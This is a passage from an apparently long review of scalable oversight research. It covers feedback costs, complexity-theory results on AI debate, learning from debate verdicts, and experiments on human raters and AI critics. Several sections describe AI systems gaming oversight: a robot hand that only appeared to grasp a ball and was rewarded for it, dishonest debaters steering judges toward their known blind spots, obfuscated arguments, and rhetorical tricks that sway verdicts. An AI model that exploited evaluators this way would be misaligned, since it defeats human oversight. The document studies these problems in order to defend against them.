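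These gains are consistent with the survey's measurement. If most annotators have already chosen Response 2, a developer can't learn much more from a comment about which answer won. But the reason in the comment can also apply to new pairs of answers, and predicting the majority's choice on the original pair doesn't measure that.

### Minutes instead of queries

A query can be a click or half an hour of work, so developers also need to know how long each kind of feedback takes. Few studies report this, and their tasks differ:

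| Task | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | Comparison | 61.5 seconds |
| | Comment on the main fault | 182.5 seconds |
| | Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds |
| Chatbot answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Comparison | about 420 seconds |
| | Comparison and marked passages | 455 seconds |
| Short programs (Chen and colleagues) | Comment and repair | 27 minutes |

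The first three rows are the fairest to compare, because Scheurer and colleagues had the same annotators do all three tasks for each post. Writing a comment took three times as long as comparing summaries and almost as long as writing a summary from scratch. Annotators may have read the post only once for all three tasks, in which case at least one task's time excludes the reading.

The comparisons also improved the summaries more than the comments did, so their advantage per minute of annotation was even larger. However, using the comparisons took more computation.

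Much of the time it takes to write a critique goes into finding something to criticise. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an experiment in which people working alone spent 6.27 minutes on a task and found 0.74 faults on average, or one every 8.5 minutes. When they could also read eight critiques from an AI model, they found 1.31 faults in the same time.

Once a reviewer has found the fault, marking its position takes little extra time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) estimates that selecting the faulty lines of a program and attaching a comment takes about five seconds. The estimate adds up standard times for thinking, moving the mouse and pressing keys, but doesn't include writing the comment.

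Richer feedback should therefore add proportionally less time as outputs get longer. For the short summaries, a comment took 121 seconds more than a comparison, which tripled the time. If both tasks required ten more minutes of reading and the comment took no longer to write, asking for a comment would add only 18% to the time. The chatbot answers fit this pattern, since marking passages added 9% to a task that already took seven minutes.

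The time each query takes can also change the ranking of demonstrations and comparisons. If demonstrating a route took 3.2 times as long as comparing two, the ratio found for writing and comparing summaries, five demonstrations would take as long as 16 comparisons. In the measurements by Larian and colleagues, 16 comparisons narrow the possible rewards almost as much as demonstrations do, so demonstrations would lose most of the lead they have at five queries. A single demonstration would still do much better than three comparisons, which take about as long. These figures combine human writing times with results from a simulated robot, and demonstrations that take a few seconds on a joystick would keep their lead for longer.

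## How hard a question each kind of oversight can reach

Counting what each query teaches assumes that the rater can answer it. To compare methods of oversight on questions that people can't answer alone, researchers have used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human with a program H that reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. H's running time grows at most as a power of the statement's length n, such as n² or n³, while the AI systems have unlimited computing power. A method ranks higher if the AI systems can learn to solve harder problems with H as the only source of supervision.

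### From direct answers to debate

A human who answers questions directly reaches the class P, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast program can solve, such as deciding whether a number is prime. Irving and colleagues associate this level with supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce people's answers. Training can average out people's random errors, but it can't take the system beyond questions that people could have answered.

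If the system proposes an answer and the human only checks it, the method reaches NP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that a fast program can check. One example is whether a school can fit 200 exams into ten time slots without giving any student two exams at once. Finding such a timetable can be extremely hard, but anyone can check one by going through the list of students. Irving and colleagues match this level with reinforcement learning from human judgments. A direct label therefore corresponds to P if it states the right answer and to NP if it judges a proposed one.

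Checking fails when the human can't find the flaw in an answer. Suppose the question is whether any program of at most 20 lines calculates the right averages for every possible file of exam marks up to a certain size. Someone who reads a proposed program may not notice that it goes wrong when a student misses an exam. A second AI system can supply a file that exposes the error, and the human then has to work through only that file. The answer to the question is "yes" if

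∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a program x such that, for every file y, H finds the result correct. Problems of this form make up Σ₂P, the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. NP is the first level.

Comparisons reach the second level too, if two systems compete to give the better answer. Irving and colleagues imagine someone who wants to know where to go on holiday and can rank any two destinations. If one debater, Alice, names anything but the best destination, the other, Bob, can name a better one and win, so Alice's only safe choice is the best one.

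Objections can also be flawed. In the same example, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each argument adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and moves it up one level of the hierarchy. The judge doesn't have to consider Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debate follows a single line of argument.

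If the number of arguments can grow as a power of the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a power of the problem's length, however long the calculation takes. One such problem is counting the primes up to some limit. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to divide the total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half with the false count:

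| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the range | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 isn't | 15 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 330 rounds. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10⁵⁰ steps.

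The full ranking looks like this:

| What the human does | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | P | Is this number prime? |
| Checks a proposed answer | NP | Can these exams fit into ten slots without clashes? |
| Judges an answer and one objection | Σ₂P | Does any 20-line program work for every file of marks? |
| Judges n steps of argument (here n = 3) | ΣₙP | Is there a timetable that the school can repair after any set of room closures? |
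| Judges a debate of polynomial length | PSPACE | Who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play? |

The human's message can be a single bit in every row.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Most researchers believe each is also strictly larger, but nobody has proved it. P could even equal PSPACE, in which case all five rows would describe the same problems. If P equalled NP, the class for any fixed number of rounds would also equal P, so a fast program could solve by itself anything a short debate could settle.

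Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", because people aren't fixed programs and nobody expects AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that, in principle, supervision doesn't have to be what limits a system, but it assumes perfect play. With real systems, debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which depends on the people and the subject. In the paper's only experiment, two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to support different answers, and an image classifier acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels revealed, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

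### Questioning separate copies

Some proofs are too long for anyone to write down. Suppose the question is whether a set of patterned tiles can cover a square floor 2¹⁰⁰ tiles wide with all the edges matching. Alice can't write out the whole floor plan, but she can say which tile goes in any position. Bob picks two neighbouring positions where the tiles don't match, and the judge asks about both.

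If Alice hears both questions, it can invent two tiles that fit together. Cross-examination prevents this by putting each question to a separate copy of Alice. Neither copy sees the other's question, so their answers will match everywhere only if they follow a floor plan that works. With a language model, the judge can get the same effect by removing earlier messages from the model's input before each question.

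*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with introducing cross-examination in 2020. Cross-examination extends debate to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

Other proposals fall between ordinary debate and cross-examination. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, an online post, places recursive reward modelling and amplification in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of AI systems trained on that person's answers or approval. An earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, had placed both methods in PSPACE, level with debate. The change came from a stronger proof, not from new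 evidence about how people judge. The earlier post notes that its results are only lower bounds, so further proofs could move a method up again.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge who gives a one-bit verdict may still have to read a long debate first. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort by a problem's debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

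Their main method is a form of cross-examination in which the judge checks one place in a long written calculation. Suppose the calculation is a circuit of 1,024 gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice claims the final output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, this takes ten bits.
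3. The judge reads Bob's ten bits, the output that Alice gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs.

The judge therefore reads at most 10 + 3 = 13 bits. If Alice is right and writes honestly, Bob can't find a faulty gate. If the true output is 1, Alice can write 0 at the end only by getting at least one gate wrong. Bob has to find that gate, and the human judge only confirms that it's wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates.

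If a circuit has few layers, Alice and Bob can instead trace a path from the final gate back to a single input, choosing one wire at each layer. With ten layers, the judge reads ten choices and that input, 11 bits in total, however many gates the circuit has.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination to prove that

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) },

where DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of a problem f with n input bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some extra help, a piece of advice of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The theorem means that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide, and for no others.

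So few bits are enough because the debaters can also debate the judge's work. In an ordinary debate whose judge is a fast program, that work can be written as a circuit with at most nᶜ gates, for some constant c. Alice writes out that circuit too, Bob challenges one gate, and a new judge reads only c · log₂ n + 3 bits. Conversely, a judge who reads a · log₂ n bits can reach only about nᵃ places in the debate, so the debaters can leave out the rest.

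The paper gives around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. This is log₂ of a million, the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every input bit. The maximum depends on c. The bound is 43 bits if the original judge's work takes n² gates, and 63 bits if it takes n³. These numbers are still tiny, but they don't measure human time, and a person may need a while to understand what a gate stands for. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and doesn't cover steps that call for human judgment instead of a fixed rule.

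### Debaters with limited computing power

Bob could win the argument about primes only if he knew the true count in every range. Real AI systems can't carry out exponentially long calculations, so debate has to work for honest debaters with more limited abilities.

In the version of debate proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, Alice writes out a complete argument that a person could check in principle, Bob points to one step, and a human judges only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. In exchange, the method gives up some of debate's reach, because it covers only answers with a complete argument of polynomial length. This class is close to NP, with human judgment allowed in the proof, and well short of PSPACE. The human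 therefore reads much less, but can't judge harder questions than they could by checking the whole argument.

The paper also covers steps on which people disagree. Suppose an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of raters would agree. If Bob disputes her estimate, the developer asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of judgments needed grows as K², where K measures how much small shifts in individual judgments can change the conclusion. If shifting the probability of every judgment by one percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by up to five points, K is 5. In the worst case, K grows with the length of the calculation, and the method doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed.

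A debate that keeps splitting a claim into smaller ones, as in the prime-counting example, spares Alice from writing everything out. But when the debaters have limited computing power, it faces the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test tells Bob that the number isn't prime. But to win, he has to choose a range that contains a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the error.

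The paper solves this by having Bob estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Alice can't gain much by challenging any of these estimates, so hiding the error no longer helps her. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

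*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. In its example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on a topic support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the claim. If most don't actually support it, Alice has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2), or a quarter of those listed. Bob can then pick a listed paper at random, with at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report.

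If Alice instead reports that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false report is enough to change the result, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. To do this, he only has to know how the conclusion depends on the reports, not which report is false. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, the fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

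If the dispute about each paper leads to another debate of the same kind, and so on for d levels, a false claim by Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so 293 repetitions catch a false claim with 99% probability. Checking every claim, with 99 at each split, would take 970,299 checks.

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgments has to grow as ρᵈ under any rules, provided the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for one judgment at a time. In arguments where every step has to be right, such as mathematical proofs, a claim depends on all q of its parts, so ρ equals q and the method saves no human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that debaters could submit the parts that must all be right as computer-checked proofs and debate the rest.

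An honest Alice still has to find an argument that isn't too sensitive and know the answer to each smaller claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) raises a different concern, that the two systems may differ in ability and both may be untruthful. It studies proofs by a single AI system instead. According to Li and colleagues, these proofs need their own conditions, such as a calculation that still gives the right answer when a small share of the human judgments are wrong.

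### Checking an answer and learning to give it

A judge may be able to check an answer that a system can't learn to give. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier theory largely overlooked this difference. A winning argument can exist without the system being able to find it. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly through raw computation. A system that seems to solve impossibly hard problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, has more likely learned regularities in the problems that nature poses. They therefore treat debate as a learning problem, with the following steps in each round:

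1. The environment poses a question.
2. A debater called Proposer predicts "yes" or "no".
3. Proposer argues for the prediction, and a debater called Responder argues against it.
4. The judge decides which answer the arguments support.
5. The debaters see this verdict, but not the right answer.

The judge follows a fixed rule. The debaters know only a set of possible rules that includes it. The right answer is the one that Proposer could defend against every objection. Even when the judge follows the rule, the verdict can be misleading if Proposer argues poorly for a right answer or Responder misses the decisive objection to a wrong one.

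How much the debaters learn depends on what they try to achieve. In one of the paper's examples, the same question comes up in every round and Proposer has two arguments to choose from. The first always leads the judge to the right answer. With the second, the judge accepts whatever answer Responder names. Suppose Responder wants only to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. A perfect Proposer would win every round, so by this standard all of Responder's strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with Proposer. Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument one time in four. If Responder always agrees, Proposer then wins every round and never changes, so the debaters make at least 25 mistakes on average over 100 rounds. If Responder instead tries to minimise regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, it always objects, and the average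 is at most 1.5 mistakes.

Minimising regret doesn't always work either. In a second example, one special question has an unknown answer, which the verdict reveals the first time the question comes up. All other questions have the answer "no", but Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, on the special question, but opposed debaters can make far more. In the worst case, every question is new and Proposer expects to lose half the rounds whatever it does. Guessing at random each time the special question appears doesn't make this worst case worse, so it counts as an optimal strategy. If the special question then comes up in all 100 rounds, the debaters make 50 mistakes on average.

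The problem here comes from the debaters' goal rather than their opposition. A Proposer that remembered the first verdict on the special question would be just as optimal in the worst case and would make at most one mistake. The example therefore shows only that opposed debaters with this goal may fail to learn. Cooperation also requires both debaters to want the right answer, which a developer may not be able to assume.

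### When some verdicts are wrong

Lechner and colleagues define a number d, the debate learning dimension, for each set of possible judges. It is the worst-case number of mistakes made by the best deterministic strategy for cooperating debaters when every verdict follows the judge's rule. For every d, they also construct a problem in which k wrong verdicts can force on the order of dk mistakes.

For d = 10, the construction has one question and 40 possible arguments. If the answer is "yes", exactly one argument proves it. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so after 20 rounds they have either found the proof or shown that there isn't one. If they alternate between predicting "yes" and "no" until then, they make ten mistakes.

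Now suppose up to five verdicts can wrongly be "no" when the debaters have presented the proof. To be sure there is no proof, the debaters have to try every argument six times. This takes 120 rounds, and the same alternating strategy results in 60 mistakes.

A method that runs 4k copies of the learning algorithm limits the damage to at most 16dk mistakes on average. The copies vote on each prediction, but only one copy, chosen at random, supplies the arguments and learns from the verdict. Each wrong verdict can therefore mislead only one copy, and at least three quarters of the copies never receive one.

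Labels are much more forgiving. When a system learns from labels, a number L, called the Littlestone dimension, plays the part of d. With k wrong labels, the best methods make at most

k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes. If L is 10 and 1,000 labels are wrong, the extra term is of order 110, so the total stays fairly close to 1,000. With d = 10 and 1,000 wrong verdicts, debate can lead to mistakes on the order of 10,000. With more examples, the error rate approaches the share of wrong labels, but in debate it can stay several times higher than the share of wrong verdicts.

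The difference arises because a label is an answer to the question, so later labels can outweigh a wrong one. In the example with 40 arguments, most verdicts rule out only one or two arguments, and one wrong verdict on the decisive argument can make the debaters repeat the whole search.

Feedback that names a distinguishing feature lies between labels and debate in one respect. Lechner and colleagues point to a general strategy for such interactive methods that also limits mistakes to the order of dk, without random choices. The strategy requires the system to know when it has made a mistake. A rater giving feature feedback reveals this by correcting the system's answer, but the verdict in a debate doesn't reveal it.

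Lechner and colleagues consider only yes-or-no verdicts, although in some other debate research the judge scores how strongly the arguments support an answer. A judge who also explained the verdict could tell the debaters whether they had the wrong answer or only a weak argument for the right one.

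## Whether people can give richer feedback reliably

The theory of debate replaces the human judge with a fixed rule, and the rankings of feedback by information assume that a known formula describes the rater's choices. The formula's rationality parameter accounts for random mistakes, but not for raters who misunderstand what the system did, who can tell that an answer is wrong but not why, or who repeat what an AI assistant told them.

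### Raters who misunderstand what happened

In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked on video as if it were holding it, so the raters gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré (2025) use this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* to argue that developers should model what raters believe. Another kind of feedback wouldn't have helped, because raters with the same false belief would have preferred this clip to an obvious miss, chosen not to stop the robot, and praised the grip in a comment.

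Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour that the rater believes took place. They describe behaviour by its features, so that a rater's score for a clip is

score = Σ b(ω) · R(ω),

where b(ω) is how strongly the rater believes feature ω is present, R(ω) is how much the rater values it, and the sum runs over all features. Suppose the features are being near the ball, worth N, and grasping it, worth G. A rater gives 11 points to the clip in which the hand only seems to hold the ball. A system that takes this at face value learns that hovering in front of the ball is worth 11 points. A developer who knows what the rater believed learns that N + G = 11. If the rater then gives 1 point to a clip in which the hand is visibly empty beside the ball, N must be 1 and G must be 10, so hovering is worth only 1 point.

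From the first clip alone, the developer couldn't have known how to divide the 11 points between the two features. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the clips linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

The hard part is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that an inexact model of these beliefs can work if it is flexible enough to include the true one, and they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments on people. Critiques could supply some of the missing information, because a false belief that can't be seen from the label "good" can be seen from the comment "good grip".

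What a reviewer can observe can matter more than how much effort it puts into the review. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) had an AI model make slides and an AI reviewer suggest improvements, varying only what the reviewer could observe. Feedback based on screenshots made the layouts worse, because the screenshots cut off anything that ran off the slide. Feedback based on the measured position of every element removed 73% of the layout defects. In a related test, an AI judge looking at screenshots rated 14 of 15 scientific figures "perfect", while direct measurement found only three without layout defects.

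The same pattern held for programs. A tool that checks only the form of the code added nothing to an ordinary critique, because the bugs appeared only when the program ran. Test results led to repairs at about 40% of the cost. Li and Shi conclude that feedback helps only to the extent that the reviewer's instrument can detect the defect. They tested AI reviewers, so applying this to people is an inference, but a person looking at a screenshot also can't see what it leaves out.

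### Knowing that something is wrong and knowing what

Even raters who see the whole output may not be able to say what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to difficult questions, with expert notes on the errors. They measured how well other experts and AI models could judge each solution and describe any error. The first column of results below is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the experts accept most of the sound material and little of the flawed material. The other columns give the share of flawed items in which the experts, or the best AI model, identified the right error.

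| Material | Experts' verdicts (F1) | Experts identified the error | Best AI model identified the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 0.55 | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.89 | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but a wrong reason | not measured | 26% | 40% |
| Legal reasoning, by sentence | 0.91 | 59% | 82% |
| Answers about Lojban, a constructed language, by sentence | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
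| Surgical reasoning, by sentence | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |

The medical figures come from a single clinician and the surgical ones from the majority vote of three, so they don't show how well doctors do in general. An AI model decided whether each description matched the reference, and it may have rejected some that were worded differently or pointed to another real error. The AI models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

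The third row matters most for critiques. Programmers usually don't notice when an argument is right that a program is broken but wrong about which line is at fault. A critique can therefore pass a second person's review because its verdict is right, and then train the system on a wrong explanation. A label would have given the developer only the correct verdict.

### AI critiques that help raters find faults

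AI models can point out faults that raters would miss, as they did in the 2022 experiment with AI critiques. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the same research showed that larger models give answers that are harder to criticise, but that these models are also better critics.

OpenAI tried this on programs with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Human reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python then spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred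 its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of the real bug. Without one, raters who don't know what is wrong with the program have to judge whether a critique is right.

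Recent AI reviewers still need this kind of filtering. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and three AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But when the AI reviewers were right, they raised more significant problems.

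Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Every system missed the other seven, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. He didn't measure false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show how much time a person would spend dismissing them.

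Raters who notice an AI's mistake don't always change their own judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with the help of AI ratings, some of which contained planted errors. When asked whether they agreed with the AI, they flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, compared with 17% when it was right. A developer who collected only the final ratings would have missed many of the experts' doubts.

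### When people lean on the assistant

The chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues suggested that people can get good answers out of an unreliable assistant. Individual participants had the following accuracy:

| Questions | People alone | Assistant alone, best method | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised exams | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Reading a long story in five minutes | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

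Participants also became more confident, sometimes overconfident. When their combined votes on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn what worked. People supervising an AI system on questions that nobody can answer wouldn't have that help.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. This suggests that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answer to the rest.

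A rough calculation shows how much this strategy can raise a person's score. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 55%. The assistant is right 60% of the time, including on the questions the person doesn't know. By deferring on those, the person scores 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%, without evaluating any arguments. But if the assistant already knew everything the person knew, they would score only 60% together. The gain could therefore shrink as models learn more. This explanation doesn't cover the reading task, where participants could ask for quotations and check them against the story.

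Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments designed to make this strategy less useful. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. They gave an initial answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the assistant was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the chat.

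Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, but always accepting the assistant's original answer would have given 75%. Participants who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. They did help when the original answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

In 72 conversations, the participant answered correctly despite the assistant's original mistake. In 20 of these, the assistant switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, the participant got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model that was wrong but consistent.

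For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, again knowing that such answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

The lists didn't help. Participants who had them scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 75% for GPT-4. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A separate group of ten, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment.

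Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer with a wrong conclusion still contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more credible. The bias persisted in a later group of participants, who received $15 for every correct answer.

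### Evidence without a verdict

If an AI's verdict biases the rater, developers can show its evidence and leave the verdict out. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI fact-checker was better than the raters overall, so the researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which it was unsure and people did better. The table shows how often raters were right:

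| Help that raters received | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | about 86% | significantly worse than without help |

The reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so they gave no significant improvement overall. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A short debate, in which raters read an argument for each verdict, had no significant effect in either case. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it.

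As raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then stopped helping, and the full report, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, made the raters less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

Debate did better in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then chose again after reading AI-written arguments. By design, about half began with a false belief about the topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before,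 48.8% after). When groups of judges cast weighted votes after a debate, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The adviser in this comparison argued for the false statement half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right only 50% of the time. In practice, an AI would usually give the answer it considers most likely. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test, using human judges and a modern leading model, in which an oversight method had beaten that kind of advice. The result from Carro and colleagues doesn't settle whether one can, because an adviser free to choose its side might have been right far more often than 57.6% of the time.

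The way arguments are presented also affects how people judge debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical techniques such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### Judges who are wrong about a few unknown questions

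A judge who is almost always right can still be unsafe. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a way to deal with this. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

Suppose there are a million possible questions and the judge's error rate ε is 0.1%, so the judge is wrong about 1,000 of them. If a debate depends on ten questions drawn at random, the judge gets all ten right with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. But the debaters choose the questions. If training rewards a dishonest debater for winning, it will tend to repeat whatever worked, including steering debates towards the 1,000 questions the judge gets wrong. It can learn this without identifying the judge's mistakes. Eventually all ten questions could come from those 1,000, and the judge would be wrong every time despite an error rate of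 0.1% across all questions. This is more serious because wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning.

Irving's remedy gives the opponent a limited right to overrule the judge. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues against it. Bob picks a rule R that marks some questions with a 1, subject to

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn from an agreed distribution. Bob can replace the judge's answer to any marked question. In the example, he can mark 1,000 questions, so if Alice's case depends on ten bad ones, he marks those and supplies different answers. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of this size.

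Some true claims fail this test, so the protection limits debate to claims with broad support. If Alice needs a majority of 10,000 questions and the judge sides with her on 8,000, Bob can reverse 1,000 answers and she still has 7,000. But if a true claim depends on one question, Bob can win by reversing that answer.

Bob's rule would usually be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to reject each question, resetting its memory every time. The developer can test the copy on randomly drawn questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many.

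The choice of distribution is harder. If it consists of questions people ordinarily face, debaters may raise strange ones that rarely occur in it. All the questions in a debate might then fall within the 0.1%, so the judge's good record on ordinary questions would be irrelevant. Bob could also overrule every answer in that debate, so Alice couldn't prove anything.

The developer could instead use the questions that trained debaters ask, taken from transcripts. But the judge would then have to be reliable on those questions, which change as the debaters learn. To be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen verdicts and find no mistakes. Rechecking them requires a panel of experts more reliable than the judge, and such a panel may not exist for the hardest questions.

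### Whether richer channels add errors or expose them

Longer feedback gives the rater more opportunities to be wrong. Suppose a rater labels 90% of faulty programs correctly and can correctly explain the fault in 60% of those cases. If the developer asks for a critique of each one, only 54% of the faulty programs will receive both the right verdict and the right explanation.

But a specific claim is easier to check than a label like "wrong". A developer can test the comment "Line 14 counts exams the student missed" by running the program on one student who missed an exam, whereas checking the label would require examining the whole program again. Keeping only the critiques that pass such a test removes most of the wrong explanations.

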